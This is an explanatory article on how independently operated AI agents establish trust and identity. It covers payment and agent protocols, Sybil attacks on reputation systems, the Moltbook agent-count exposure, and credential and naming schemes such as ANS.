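# Trust and Fake Identities Among Independently Operated AI Agents

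## Agents run by different parties and the grounds on which they trust each other

An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that acts towards other parties with little human review of each step. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. Many agents work inside a single company that controls them all. Others deal with agents run by other operators when they look for a service, choose a supplier and pay it. No common authority tells them which suppliers are reliable, and one party can pose as many suppliers or many satisfied customers. Researchers who study trust among independently operated agents ask how a buyer can tell good suppliers from bad ones, and how much a party with many false identities can distort the buyer's judgement.

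*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations place agents in a shared environment and follow agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure that no central authority governs. The deploying organisation can apply fewer controls itself under federated governance than under singular governance, and fewer still in open environments.

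A freight company might use an agent to help plan its sailings. The agent needs hourly wind readings for a harbour, and a public catalogue lists five providers, A to E. Each provider is also an agent and appears to have a different operator, and the freight company has never dealt with any of them. The buying agent must pick one, pay it a few cents and pass the readings to the company's planning software. If the readings are stale or invented, a ship may wait outside the harbour needlessly or enter it in a gale.

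### From the catalogue to the payment

The transaction uses three protocols, which are published rules for exchanging messages. Agents in different organisations use Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol to describe themselves and send one another requests. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a language model to outside tools and data sources. x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released in May 2025, lets an agent pay for a web resource within the web request.

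The buying agent first fetches each provider's AgentCard, a file stored at a standard web address that lists the provider's identity, skills and contact details. Suppose it chooses provider C. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes the payment in three steps. The buying agent asks for the readings, and C's server replies with the web status code 402, "Payment Required", and its terms. The buying agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to transfer a few cents in a stablecoin, a digital token that tracks the dollar. A third party, the facilitator, verifies the payment and settles it on a blockchain. C's server then delivers the readings, and the buying agent passes them to the planning software through MCP.

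Nothing in this sequence tests whether C is honest or competent. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) points out that A2A works with unverified AgentCards and leaves vetting to each deployment. MCP defines no cryptographic identity, signing or enforcement of trust, according to *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026). An x402 payment is final (*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, 2026), so the freight company cannot reverse it if the file turns out to be worthless. Of the five agent protocols in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), the only one about trust is ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard for public registries of agents and of feedback about them.

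### Who it is, what it may do, and whether it will deliver

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) defines an identity as an abstract representation that persists across many communications, and distinguishes it from the entity, the party behind it. The simplest kind of identity derives from a cryptographic key. An agent signs its messages with a private key, and anyone can check the signatures against the matching public key. Nobody else can forge such an identity, but other agents can't tell from it how many other keys the same party holds.

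Establishing an identity therefore settles only part of what the buyer needs to know. Sharif's framework, an individual discussion draft with no standing as an internet standard, separates three questions: who is acting, whether the actor has permission, and whether others should trust it in future. For the freight company, the answers are as follows.

- Who is this? C's key belongs to a particular registered company.
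- What is it allowed to do? That company holds a licence to resell the harbour station's readings. (C's operator has the same question about the buyer: may this agent spend its company's money?)
- Will it do the job well? The readings will be fresh and correct.

Identity, licensing and data quality are separate grounds for trust. A company with a verified name and a valid licence can sell readings that are six hours old, and an anonymous provider can sell excellent ones. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an identity should link the operator, the service address, the software version, the authority over the wallet, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. A key alone reveals little of this, and few buyers will find all of it in one place.

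*A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) defines one agent's trust in another as its prediction that the other will provide a good service outcome. Hu and Rong add, from the philosophical literature, that trust holds in one direction and for one task, and that it exposes whoever extends it to a loss. The freight company, for example, may trust C for wind readings but not for tide tables. In software, a rule must turn the prediction into a decision about whether the buying agent pays C and uses the readings.

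Reputation, by contrast, is a summary of reports about an identity's past conduct, which others use to predict its future conduct. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru) describes a reputation system as a way for many parties to quantify the trust between them. Two buyers can rightly act differently on the same score when their stakes differ, as when one is choosing a screensaver and the other is steering a ship.

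### Six grounds of trust

Hu and Rong compared the assumptions behind agent protocols and distinguished six grounds on which one agent can rely on another: claim, brief, proof, stake, reputation and constraint.

A claim is an agent's own description of itself. C, for example, promises in its AgentCard to provide hourly readings that are never more than ten minutes old. Claims are easy to make, and buyers need them because no outside body could certify whether C has capacity free at this minute. But anyone can write one, and a claim can be false without being a lie, since a language model may describe skills it lacks. A brief, Hu and Rong's word for a credential, is a signed statement about the agent that others can verify. For instance, the national weather service certifies that C's operator may distribute its readings. C can no longer invent the endorsement, but the buyer now depends on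 the issuer's care, on a quick way to withdraw certificates that should no longer be trusted, and on a secure link between the certificate and C's key.

Proof gives the buyer something to check directly. The weather station signs each reading, and the buying agent verifies the signature to confirm that the reading came from that station and that nobody has altered it since. More elaborate techniques include zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation followed a stated rule without disclosing its inputs. All of these methods need a task that someone can specify precisely, and the more elaborate ones take time and money. Each method also proves only a specific claim. A valid signature doesn't show that a reading is accurate, because the station will also sign wrong readings from a badly mounted wind gauge.

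With stake, C's operator deposits a bond, say $500, and loses it if an arbiter establishes that C sold invented readings. This works when the operator minds losing the money, someone can reliably establish fault, and the bond exceeds the gain from cheating. The penalty comes after the event, too late to help a ship already caught in a gale. Reputation, for the buyer, means the ratings that earlier customers gave C. Ratings can reflect qualities that no proof can establish, such as how C copes when a sensor fails. They adjust as C changes, but slowly, and a new provider has none. An operator can also behave well on many small orders in order to cheat on a large one.

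Constraint limits the harm a provider can do, whether or not it is trustworthy. The freight company caps each purchase at one dollar, opens incoming files in an isolated program with no access to its other systems, and requires a second source before a wind reading can trigger a sailing. These limits don't help the buying agent choose the best of the five providers. Hu and Rong call constraint a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it.

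The paper concludes that no single mechanism is enough to establish trust. This conclusion depends on analysis of designs and earlier literature, not on experiments with agents. The arguments hold up well in the buyer's case, because each ground for trust depends on something it cannot guarantee. A bond needs someone to establish fault, and a certificate needs a careful issuer.

Hu and Rong recommend matching the grounds for trust to the stakes. For reading public data or drafting text, they accept an agent's claims and whatever credentials are available. For actions with material consequences, they ask for proofs, along with stake or insurance comparable to the worst possible loss. Life-critical uses also need human oversight. Reputation may help rank providers at any level, but in their view it should never replace the other checks. A wind reading, for example, may need stronger checks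 if a company uses it to bring a ship in tonight than if it uses it to sketch next month's schedule.

Combining grounds for trust helps most when they fail for different reasons, but some of the six share a weakness. Bonds and ratings both attach to identities, so a party that can create identities freely can spread small bonds over many of them, risking little on each, and use them to rate itself.

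### The Sybil attack and its forms

In a Sybil attack, one party uses several identities and presents them as separate parties. The name comes from the book *Sybil*, about a woman with dissociative identity disorder. Douceur, then at Microsoft Research, was concerned with networks that copy a file or a task to several machines for safety. The copies give no protection if a single machine answers under all the names. He argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. A data company that openly runs fifty agents is not deceiving anyone, but it would be if it presented them as fifty companies.

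An attacker can target the freight company's agent in several ways, and a defence against one may not work against another. Suppose the attacker is provider D's operator. It can create two hundred fictitious customers, have each buy one reading from D, and post two hundred top ratings. The money spent on the readings comes back to the operator. It can also use the same customers to give its rival C the lowest rating. A rule that discounts suspicious praise of D would not repair C's score.

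Whitewashing needs only one identity at a time. D sells stale readings, collects bad ratings, then drops its name and returns as F with a clean record. Counting the identities active today would not reveal the switch. The usual response is to distrust newcomers until they have earned a record, which also disadvantages honest newcomers. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) treats this disadvantage as an inherent social drawback of pseudonyms that are easy to obtain.

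Outvoting does not require reputation. A cautious buyer might ask all five providers for the wind speed and accept the figure most of them report. If one party runs B, D and E, that party sets the figure. Some systems are vulnerable to several forms of attack at once. In the design presented in *Fortytwo* (2025), AI models rank one another's answers to choose the best. The paper describes an attacker whose many nodes produce low-effort answers, rank each other high and rank honest nodes low. The attacker's answer wins regardless of its quality, and the false nodes gain reputation for the next round.

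Separate operators can agree to praise one another, and a single operator can build an honest record and then exploit it. Neither abuse involves a false identity, so even a perfect guarantee that A, B, C, D and E are five different companies would not prevent either.

### The scale in late 2026

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based registries held more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026, and that the x402 payment protocol processed over 160 million payments in the year before June 2026. The first figure comes from the tracking site 8004scan and the second from Coinbase, which has an interest in reporting a large number. Most of the payments are tiny. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which describes choosing new providers as a core problem in these markets, covers 66 million agent transactions made over 157 days on 16 blockchains. They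 totaled $6.1 million, or about nine cents each on average.

Neither headline count shows how many parties take part. A registration proves only that somebody wrote an entry. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days on Base, one of the blockchains that x402 uses. In 21.2 per cent of them, the payer and the payee were the same wallet, or the money circled inside a closed group. Another 63.8 per cent moved within a cluster of linked wallets, which need not be fraud, since a firm that holds wallets for many customers' agents produces the same pattern. That leaves only 15 per cent that might be trade between independent parties. Inflating the count is also cheap, since the facilitators, who bear the transaction fees, paid about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments.

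The catalogue where agents look for sellers also has far more listings than sellers who have been paid. In June 2026, Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings for Base, which led to 811 distinct payment addresses. Only 249 of those addresses had ever earned at least ten dollars. Two websites that generate listings from templates accounted for 77 per cent of the catalogue.

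## Why many identities cannot be told from many parties without an authority

Counting the wallets and listings on Base more carefully would not show how many parties are behind them. This follows from four short proofs that Douceur gives for his claim that only an authority can realistically rule out Sybil attacks. The proofs don't depend on what the machines in a network do, so they also apply to the freight company's five weather providers.

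### Parties that meet only through messages

In Douceur's model, correct entities follow the system's rules, while faulty ones may do anything their resources allow. Each entity has one connection to a shared network, and every message it sends reaches all the others within a bounded time. A message is a string of bits, and the receiver learns only what those bits reveal about the sender. Two entities can communicate privately using public-key cryptography. The model has no direct wires between entities, because a wire to a particular machine would already identify that machine as a distinct party.

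Douceur deliberately made the model easier for the defender than real networks are, since nobody in it can block a message or flood the network. If an attacker can pass as many parties even under these conditions, more favorable assumptions will not help the defender.

Without an authority, a correct entity, such as the freight company's buying agent, can accept a new identity in two ways. It can test the identity directly, or it can rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for the new one.

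In a direct test, two parties can show that they are distinct only by doing something that one party could not do alone, which means using up a limited resource. Douceur gives three examples: replying within a short interval, storing a large block of incompressible data, and solving a computational puzzle. Asking questions is not enough, since one party can answer them under any number of names.

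### Testing identities directly

The weakest honest party must be able to pass the test, so one identity needs no more than that party's resources, and g identities need no more than g times that amount. An attacker with ρ times the weakest party's resources can therefore present ⌊ρ⌋ identities (ρ rounded down to a whole number), which is Douceur's first lemma.

Suppose the freight company gives every provider ten seconds to solve a puzzle. The smallest honest provider owns a server with four processor cores, so the company makes the puzzle as hard as that server can solve in time. D's operator rents 250 cores, enough to pass as 62 providers (250 / 4 = 62.5). Doubling the difficulty cuts this to 31 but shuts out the smallest honest provider. To limit D's operator to one identity, the puzzle would have to require more than 125 cores, and every provider with fewer would fail it.

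That calculation holds only if the buyer tests everyone at the same moment. Otherwise, the second lemma applies, and a single attacker can present as many identities as it likes. The attacker uses its resources to pass the test as D1, then reuses them to pass as D2 after the first test ends. Even the four-core server, passing one test every ten seconds, would collect 360 identities in an hour.

Storage is a partial exception. The buyer can keep asking for fresh excerpts of the stored data, so that the attacker can never free the disk for another identity. But the test works only if it fills most of an honest party's disk, which leaves a provider little room for weather data. Douceur suggests using data for the test that is worth storing anyway, encrypted differently for each identity.

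### Relying on identities already accepted

A buyer with too many strangers to test might accept any identity that q accepted identities vouch for. By the third lemma, m colluding faulty parties can then obtain unlimited identities if m is at least q, or if their combined resources are at least (q + m) times the minimum.

If there are q or more colluders, each needs only its own legitimate identity, and together they can vouch for anyone. A smaller group of m colluders can do the same if it has q + m units of the minimum resource in total. By the first lemma, each colluder can present as many identities as it has whole units. Rounding down wastes less than one unit per colluder, so the group loses less than m units in all and still has enough for q identities. Those q identities can then vouch for any number of new names, none of which has to pass a test.

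With the four-core puzzle, three colluding companies need at most 13 units of four cores, or 52 cores, to defeat a rule of ten vouchers. Say they have 22, 18 and 12 cores, which makes 5.5, 4.5 and 3 units. Only whole units count, so they pass the test as 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 providers. Any ten of these can vouch for a thirteenth provider, and then for a thousand more, without any more computing. If the rule required a hundred vouchers, the colluders would need at most 412 cores, while an honest newcomer would have to persuade a hundred strangers. Douceur adds that the number of faulty parties probably grows with the system, so a fixed threshold becomes less safe over time.

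The fourth lemma shows that one attacker with minimal resources can present ⌊n/q⌋ identities without collusion if the honest parties do not coordinate when they run their tests. Here n is the number of honest parties and q is the number of vouchers an identity needs. The attacker divides the honest parties into groups of q and passes each group's tests under a different name. Each name is then vouched for by q honest parties who tested it properly. With 100 honest parties and a threshold of ten, the attacker gets ten identities. A system that can tolerate faults in a third of its identities could then tolerate faults in only a thirtieth of its parties.

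Coordinated testing is difficult too, because a disk full of one tester's data has no room for another's. Puzzles are more flexible, because Douceur shows how a party can merge many testers' challenges into one and solve it for all of them. A tester can compare answers to catch a party that has used one merged solution for two names.

### How far the result reaches

An entity can therefore tell parties apart without an authority only if three conditions hold. All parties must have nearly the same resources, everyone must test every identity at the same time, and the number of vouchers required must exceed the number of faulty parties in the whole system. The lemmas are proved mathematically, but Douceur's 2002 claim that no large system can meet these conditions is a judgement about the world. The claim seems to hold for agent markets, where a hobbyist with a laptop may compete with a company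 that owns a data centre, and where new agents arrive at all hours.

The result applies to strangers. If the freight company has bought forecasts from two weather bureaus for ten years and visited both offices, it knows that they are separate parties.

The result does not rule out certification either, although how well certificates work in practice is a separate question. An authority can succeed where the tests fail because it has evidence from outside the network, such as a passport, an entry in a company register or a visit. Many systems rely on an authority without acknowledging it. Douceur's examples include a storage system that named machines partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on ICANN, a body that coordinates those addresses. A proposed privacy feature for newer addresses would have removed much of the central allocation that the storage system relied on, even though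 its designers had changed nothing. An agent's web address gives similarly weak protection, because the domain name system ensures that two names differ, but one company can own both.

Douceur calls the authority "logically centralized", meaning that it can have many members, but they must give consistent answers. Fifty registrars that share one list can tell whether a company already has an identity, but if they never compare lists, the company can register once with each. The registrars must also know one another by some other means, or one party could pose as several of them.

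Fake identities can also be expensive or harmless. With a simultaneous test, the attacker with 250 cores gets only 62 identities, and it may not create them if each one costs more than it earns. The lemmas concern which identities a party accepts, not how much influence it then gives them. For example, an attacker who can cast a thousand votes does no harm to a buyer that never counts votes.

### People, copies and companies

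Douceur wanted each entity to have one identity, and assumed that entities are separate units. This was reasonable for machines in 2002. It is much less clear what an authority should count when AI agents apply for identities, because anyone can copy software at almost no cost.

Proof of personhood is the established answer for humans. It is a family of schemes that give each person exactly one identity, usually so that each has one vote. In one version, people gather in person at set times and each receives a token, which works because nobody can be in two places at once. The Idena network has its members solve puzzles within the same two-minute window. World ID, developed by the company Tools for Humanity, scans a person's iris and checks that it has not been registered before. The gatherings come close to meeting Douceur's conditions, because everyone has one body and takes the test at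 the same time.

An agent has no body, and its operator can run a thousand copies that attend a thousand online meetings at the same time. A personhood credential can show that a human is behind an agent, but it counts humans, which is awkward in a market of companies. If every employee's credential could back one agent, a weather bureau with 5,000 staff would have 5,000 votes and a two-person rival would have two. People can also rent out their credentials.

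*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) approaches the question from law, where someone has to decide whom to hold liable. It distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties each action of an AI to a human who is responsible for it, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever caused the harm. A market could plausibly count running copies, models, operators or legal entities, and the totals differ in three awkward cases.

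| Unit counted | One firm runs 10,000 honest copies | Two firms rent the same model | One person owns five shell companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | 10,000 | Two or more | As many as the person starts |
| Model | One, if all copies use it | One | One or more, as the person chooses |
| Operator | One | Two | One |
| Legal entity | One | Two | Five |

If each running copy gets a vote, the 10,000 honest agents have 10,000 votes, but any attacker can start enough copies to match them in an afternoon. Copies are also poor units to count because they don't last. Arbel and colleagues describe agents that split into swarms for a single task and disappear when it ends. They also ask which of two copies continues the original if each keeps part of its memory.

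Counting models undercounts parties that share one. Two competing weather firms that rent the same model have separate customers, data and bank accounts, and treating them as one party would erase real competition. The shared model does matter when a buyer wants independent opinions, since both firms may make the same mistake. An agent can also use several models during a task, or change models while keeping its key and ratings.

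Treating the operator as the unit gives the sensible answer in all three cases, but the operator is also the hardest unit to observe. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a blockchain agent by its identifier, keys, declared capabilities, model and degree of autonomy. The definition omits the operator, so one party with two identifiers has two agents, and nothing in the formal description connects them.

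Legal entities are easier to look up, and forming each one takes some money and paperwork. Arbel and colleagues say, loosely, that starting another copy of a model is millions of times easier than creating a corporate identity. But a company register may not show who owns a company, because many American states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing its owners. Federal rules on reporting owners also exempt companies created in the United States, as Arbel and colleagues note. A buyer who finds D and E in a company register knows that two companies exist, but may still be dealing with one person.

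One proposed remedy is the "A-corp", a kind of company that does not yet exist in law, which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. Each official act would carry the company's digital certificate, and a register would disclose the owners. Buyers could then group companies by owner, which would deal with shell companies unless an owner paid other people to lend their names.

Even the operator can be the wrong unit to count. Suppose a hosting firm runs 10,000 agents, each for a different customer who chooses and pays for its purchases. The firm is responsible for the software, but the customers have separate interests, and their ratings of provider C may be independent. In a thought experiment by Arbel and colleagues, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, the law must treat them as two people,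 because punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each is equally content when either of them succeeds, the law must treat them as one, or they will arrange for one to take the punishment while the other keeps the gains.

The same test applies to ratings and votes. Identities should be counted together if one party controls them or collects what they gain, and separately otherwise. Grouping identities by operator is usually a good approximation, but applying the test properly requires facts about control and money that no signature contains.

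### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote, shows how far identities can outnumber parties. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026, and it soon advertised 1.5 million agents. According to a widely repeated finding, only about 17,000 humans were behind them.

The figure comes from *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz. Its researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found a key to Moltbook's database in the code that the site sent to their browsers. Such keys are often harmless, but Moltbook had not set the rules that limit what a visitor can do with one, so anyone with this key could read and change every table. One table listed the agents. Another listed their owners, with email addresses and X handles, and had slightly more than 17,000 entries. The two totals give an average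 of about 88 agents per owner. Wiz alerted Moltbook on 31 January, and the site fixed the last of the flaws early the next day.

Wiz found no limit on how fast anyone could register agents and no check that an agent was an AI. A person could post as an "agent" with a simple web request. The exposed table also held every agent's login token, so until the repair anyone could have taken over any account, whereas Douceur assumed that nobody could steal an identity.

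The ratio of 88 may not be the number of agents per person, because Wiz compared the sizes of two tables and did not trace each of the 1.5 million agents to a human. Each entry in the owners table is an account, and Wiz did not establish that each account belonged to a different person. Someone with several email addresses could appear several times. Agents could also exist without an owner. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that linking an agent to a human operator was optional.

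A single owner may also have inflated the average. Gal Nagli of Wiz told the Associated Press that he had his own agent register a million Moltbook users, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*. If the total includes all of them, he accounted for two-thirds of the agents, and the other owners had about 29 each on average. Nagli said he could register a million agents in minutes, according to Nolan (2026) in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*.

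Moltbook had a central authority when all this happened. One company ran the site, kept its single database and had complete control over who could join. It could have checked whether different identities belonged to different parties, but it did not. Douceur's argument shows why strangers need an authority, but it does not guarantee that any particular authority will do the checking.

Far fewer agents took part than registered. The site's homepage at one point claimed more than 2.8 million agents. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, collected posts and comments from 55,932 agents over fourteen days. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 over a longer period but could not determine which acted on their own and which were operated by a human. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that only a few tens of new active agents were appearing each day by early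 October.

Accounts' activity may also fail to show whether one party controls them. Li found four accounts that had written 131,399 comments, about 32 per cent of those in the initial collection, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between them was 12 seconds. Li first takes this as proof of a single human controller. Later in the same paper, Li compares the wording of the comments and finds more variety than among ordinary accounts. Li says this counts against a single operator, though one operator using many different prompts could also produce it. The timing is good evidence of coordination, but even with every comment available to read, it remains unclear whether one party ran the four accounts or several parties cooperated.

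## Credentials that cross organisational boundaries

A company register holds a record of C's operator, and the national weather service knows whether that operator has a licence. The freight company's buying agent can use this information only if it arrives in a form that software can check within seconds. A credential has that form because it is a signed statement. The checking has to end with an issuer whose statements the buyer accepts without further proof. Engineers call such an issuer a trust anchor.

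Checking credentials is routine inside one company, because the company issues every credential and chooses which issuers its machines accept. It is harder between companies, because one must judge authority issued under the other's trust anchor (*Cross-Org Agent Delegation*, draft, August 2026), and the two usually have no agreement that covers the transaction. The freight company and C's operator are in this position.

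### From the weather service to the wind reading

Suppose the weather service is the trust anchor and the buying agent already stores its public key. The freight company's engineers must have obtained that key from the weather service itself, since a key supplied by C would prove nothing. C then presents two signed statements:

- The weather service states that a certain public key belongs to company 4471, which may sell readings from the harbour station until 31 December.
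- Company 4471 states that another public key belongs to its agent C, which may sell wind readings from that station, at up to one dollar each, until Friday.

The buying agent works through them in six steps.

1. It checks the weather service's signature with the stored key, and so has a reason to accept company 4471's key.
2. It uses company 4471's key to check the signature on the other statement, and so has a reason to accept C's key.
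3. It sends C a random number, which C signs with its private key. The two statements are not secret, so an impostor could copy them, but not this signature.
4. It checks that neither statement has expired.
5. It checks that the offer falls within the limits of both statements.
6. It asks whether the weather service has withdrawn the licence, or company 4471 has withdrawn C's mandate.

At the fifth step, permission may shrink along the chain but never grow. If company 4471 had written that C may also sell tide tables, the buyer should ignore it, because the weather service never gave the company that right. If C passes the job to a sub-agent with a price limit of five dollars, the limit is still one dollar. The final agent's authority is effectively the intersection of everything the earlier links allow. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* recommends this rule and explains why current practice falls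 short. Many systems use bearer tokens, digital passes that work for any holder. Often only the issuer's internal policy prevents a later holder from having more authority than an earlier one, and an outside buyer can't confirm this from the token.

C can run the same six checks on the buying agent, whose mandate from the freight company might allow it to spend one dollar per purchase. C may need a different trust anchor for this, such as a shipping registry.

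The sixth step, revocation, is the hardest to do well. If a thief copies C's private key on Monday, a buyer that checks only the mandate's dates will accept the thief until the mandate expires on Friday. Company 4471 could issue mandates that last an hour, but C would then need 24 of them a day and would stop trading whenever the company's signing service failed. An online check catches the theft sooner, but it fails when the status service is down and can reveal to the issuer who is buying from whom. Sharif proposes an "agent passport" that anyone with the issuer's public key can verify offline. This is quick and private, but a buyer that stays offline cannot learn that the issuer has withdrawn the passport.

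### Who can vouch and who can revoke

The example has one anchor and one company beneath it. A market with thousands of companies needs a way to decide who may vouch for whom, and there are four main models.

In a single hierarchy, one root approves issuers, the issuers vouch for companies, and the companies vouch for their agents. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) runs such a hierarchy for companies. It oversees the legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that financial regulators use to tell companies apart, and the vLEI, a digital version in the form of a signed credential. GLEIF approves the issuers, which check companies and give them credentials. A company can then have credentials issued to people who act for it in named roles. An agent's mandate could be another credential in this chain. The buyer needs to store only one root key, but everyone depends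 on the root's honesty and security.

A federation, which can have several anchors, lets separate organisations accept each other's credentials under agreed rules. In OpenID Federation, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, each member publishes a signed description of itself that names its superior, and the superior publishes a signed statement of the member's keys and the rules the member must follow. The buying agent starts at C's operator and follows the chain of superiors until it reaches an anchor on its own list. If weather companies belong to a meteorological federation and shipping companies to a maritime one, the freight company can add the meteorological anchor to its list, or the maritime anchor can vouch for the meteorological one on behalf of all its members. A superior expels a company by ceasing to publish the statement about it and letting old copies expire.

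The encryption program PGP, which Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, uses a web of trust instead. Users sign one another's keys, and each user decides whose signatures to count. By default, the program GnuPG accepts a key if one fully trusted person or three partly trusted people have signed it. A thousand fake keys that sign one another have no effect on the freight company, because it has not chosen to trust any of them. However, GnuPG will also accept a fake key if three partly trusted people sign it carelessly, and a small company may know nobody who can vouch for a weather provider abroad. Owners can revoke their own keys and signers can withdraw their signatures, but nobody can ban someone else's key for all users.

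The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes standards for decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials. Anyone can create a decentralised identifier, which points to a document listing its holder's public keys. A verifiable credential is a signed statement in a standard format, often about the holder of such an identifier. C's operator could hold a licence from the weather service and a registration from a chamber of commerce, and could choose which to show. Neither issuer needs to know about the other.

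| Arrangement | Who can vouch for C's operator | Who can revoke | Harm from one bad issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single hierarchy | Issuers that the root approves | The issuer, or the root above it | False companies that every buyer accepts, until the root removes the issuer |
| Federation | A superior under any anchor the buyer accepts | The superior, or an anchor above it | False companies in one branch, which a buyer can drop |
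| Web of trust | People the buyer has chosen as vouchers | The voucher or the key's owner | Any number of false keys if the buyer trusts it fully, none alone if partly |
| Decentralised identifiers with credentials | Any issuer the buyer accepts | The issuer | False credentials that mislead every buyer who accepts that issuer |

Decentralised identifiers are best understood as a common format that a hierarchy, a federation or a web of trust can use. They don't show a buyer whom to trust. D's operator can generate a million of them in an afternoon, so a buyer should give an identifier no weight until an issuer the buyer accepts has issued a credential for it. A federation looks like the best fit for the freight company, because a meteorological body can judge weather companies better than a maritime body can.

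### Proposals built for agents

A2A already has a modest version of this. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* (2026) reports that version 0.3 of the protocol, released in July 2025, let operators sign their AgentCards, and that more than 150 organisations supported A2A by March 2026. A signature shows that nobody has changed the card since the holder of a certain key signed it, but the buyer still needs a reason to accept that key from somewhere other than the card.

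In April 2026 Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 indexed MCP servers and found that 99.4 per cent had no cryptographic identity verification, message signing or protection against replayed messages. The survey has a single author and appears in a document that argues for new identity standards, but its result is unsurprising because MCP itself lacks these protections.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) adds links above the card by tying each agent to a domain name. The original 2025 version was a conceptual design. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) specifies a working protocol. It opens with the example of a company whose payment agent receives an instruction to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker can register a similar-looking domain and get a valid web certificate for it, because the usual certificate proves only control of the domain.

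To join, C's operator asks a registration authority to register, say, version 1.0.0 of an agent at wind.company4471.example. The authority asks the operator to place a particular value in the domain's records or on its website, which only someone in control of the domain can do. It then arranges for a public certificate authority to issue a certificate that secures the web address, and for a private certificate authority to issue one that names the agent and its version. The registration authority then enters the registration in a transparency log, a public record built so that anyone can detect a deleted or altered entry.

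A buyer chooses how much to verify. At the level Courtney and colleagues call Bronze, the buyer checks only the web certificate. Silver also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in the domain's own records, and Gold adds proof that the registration is in the log. These levels describe what the buyer has checked, so two buyers may reach different levels with the same agent. If the log is unreachable, the buyer's software falls back to Silver and records the downgrade. This lets trade continue, but an attacker who can cut a buyer off from the log can remove the strongest check. For a $50,000 payment, waiting until the log is reachable would be safer.

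Courtney and colleagues require a new version number and certificate whenever an operator changes its agent's software. The log therefore shows which version the operator declared, and when, but not which software is running. When the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to launch ANS as an open standard, it said that users would be able to verify an agent's permissions and whether its code remained unchanged. This claim goes further than Courtney and colleagues, who leave checks on running code to future work. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, propose binding the responsible user, the agent's code and a blockchain identity together, but their evidence for this is a prototype that measures how much work the verification takes.

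ANS is partly in use. GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* gives a production address where operators can register agents, complete the domain check and receive both certificates. The protocol is still a draft, and several of its authors work for companies with an interest in its success, including GoDaddy. In May 2026, the Linux Foundation launched DNS-AID, an open-source project that publishes agents' addresses through the domain name system. DNS-AID helps a buyer find C's server, while ANS provides evidence about who registered it.

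Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, leaves more of the decision to the buyer. In one option, each buyer keeps its own list of issuer keys and gives an agent the top tier, "verified", only if a key on the list signed the agent's founding record. An agent whose operator only asserts its affiliation gets the middle tier and a warning. But Hood also lets an operator declare the tier in the agent's identity document, and that declaration overrides the tier in the founding record. A buyer that reads only the declared tier is relying on the operator's own claim, so it should check the signature against its list.

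Researchers have proposed other designs, none of which is an established standard. The NANDA index, which Raskar and colleagues described in 2025, keeps only a short entry for each agent and points to a separate file of signed facts about it, so the facts can change often without overloading the index. Chan and colleagues, in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), suggested giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The identifier would link to information such as safety certifications and whom to contact if the system malfunctions. South and colleagues, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), extended OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind most "sign in with" buttons. Their design gives a service separate tokens for the user, the agent and the authority the user has delegated to the agent.

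Companies are now pursuing delegation more actively than any other part of the chain, mainly for shopping. According to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce*, the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, set up groups to write delegation specifications. Google contributed its Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard its Verifiable Intent framework. Meta and the software company Sierra announced a Personal Agent Protocol in October 2026, but its first specification was still planned, according to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*. These schemes mostly protect a shop from an agent that exceeds its customer's instructions. They would help C confirm the buying agent's spending limit, but do little to help the freight company choose among five providers.

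### The standards at the end of 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, which expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. Most of the IETF documents among the proposals above are individual submissions with no formal endorsement, and they compete with one another. At an International Telecommunication Union workshop in June, Williams (2026) listed designs that put information about agents in domain records, at a fixed web address, in a central directory or in federated registries.

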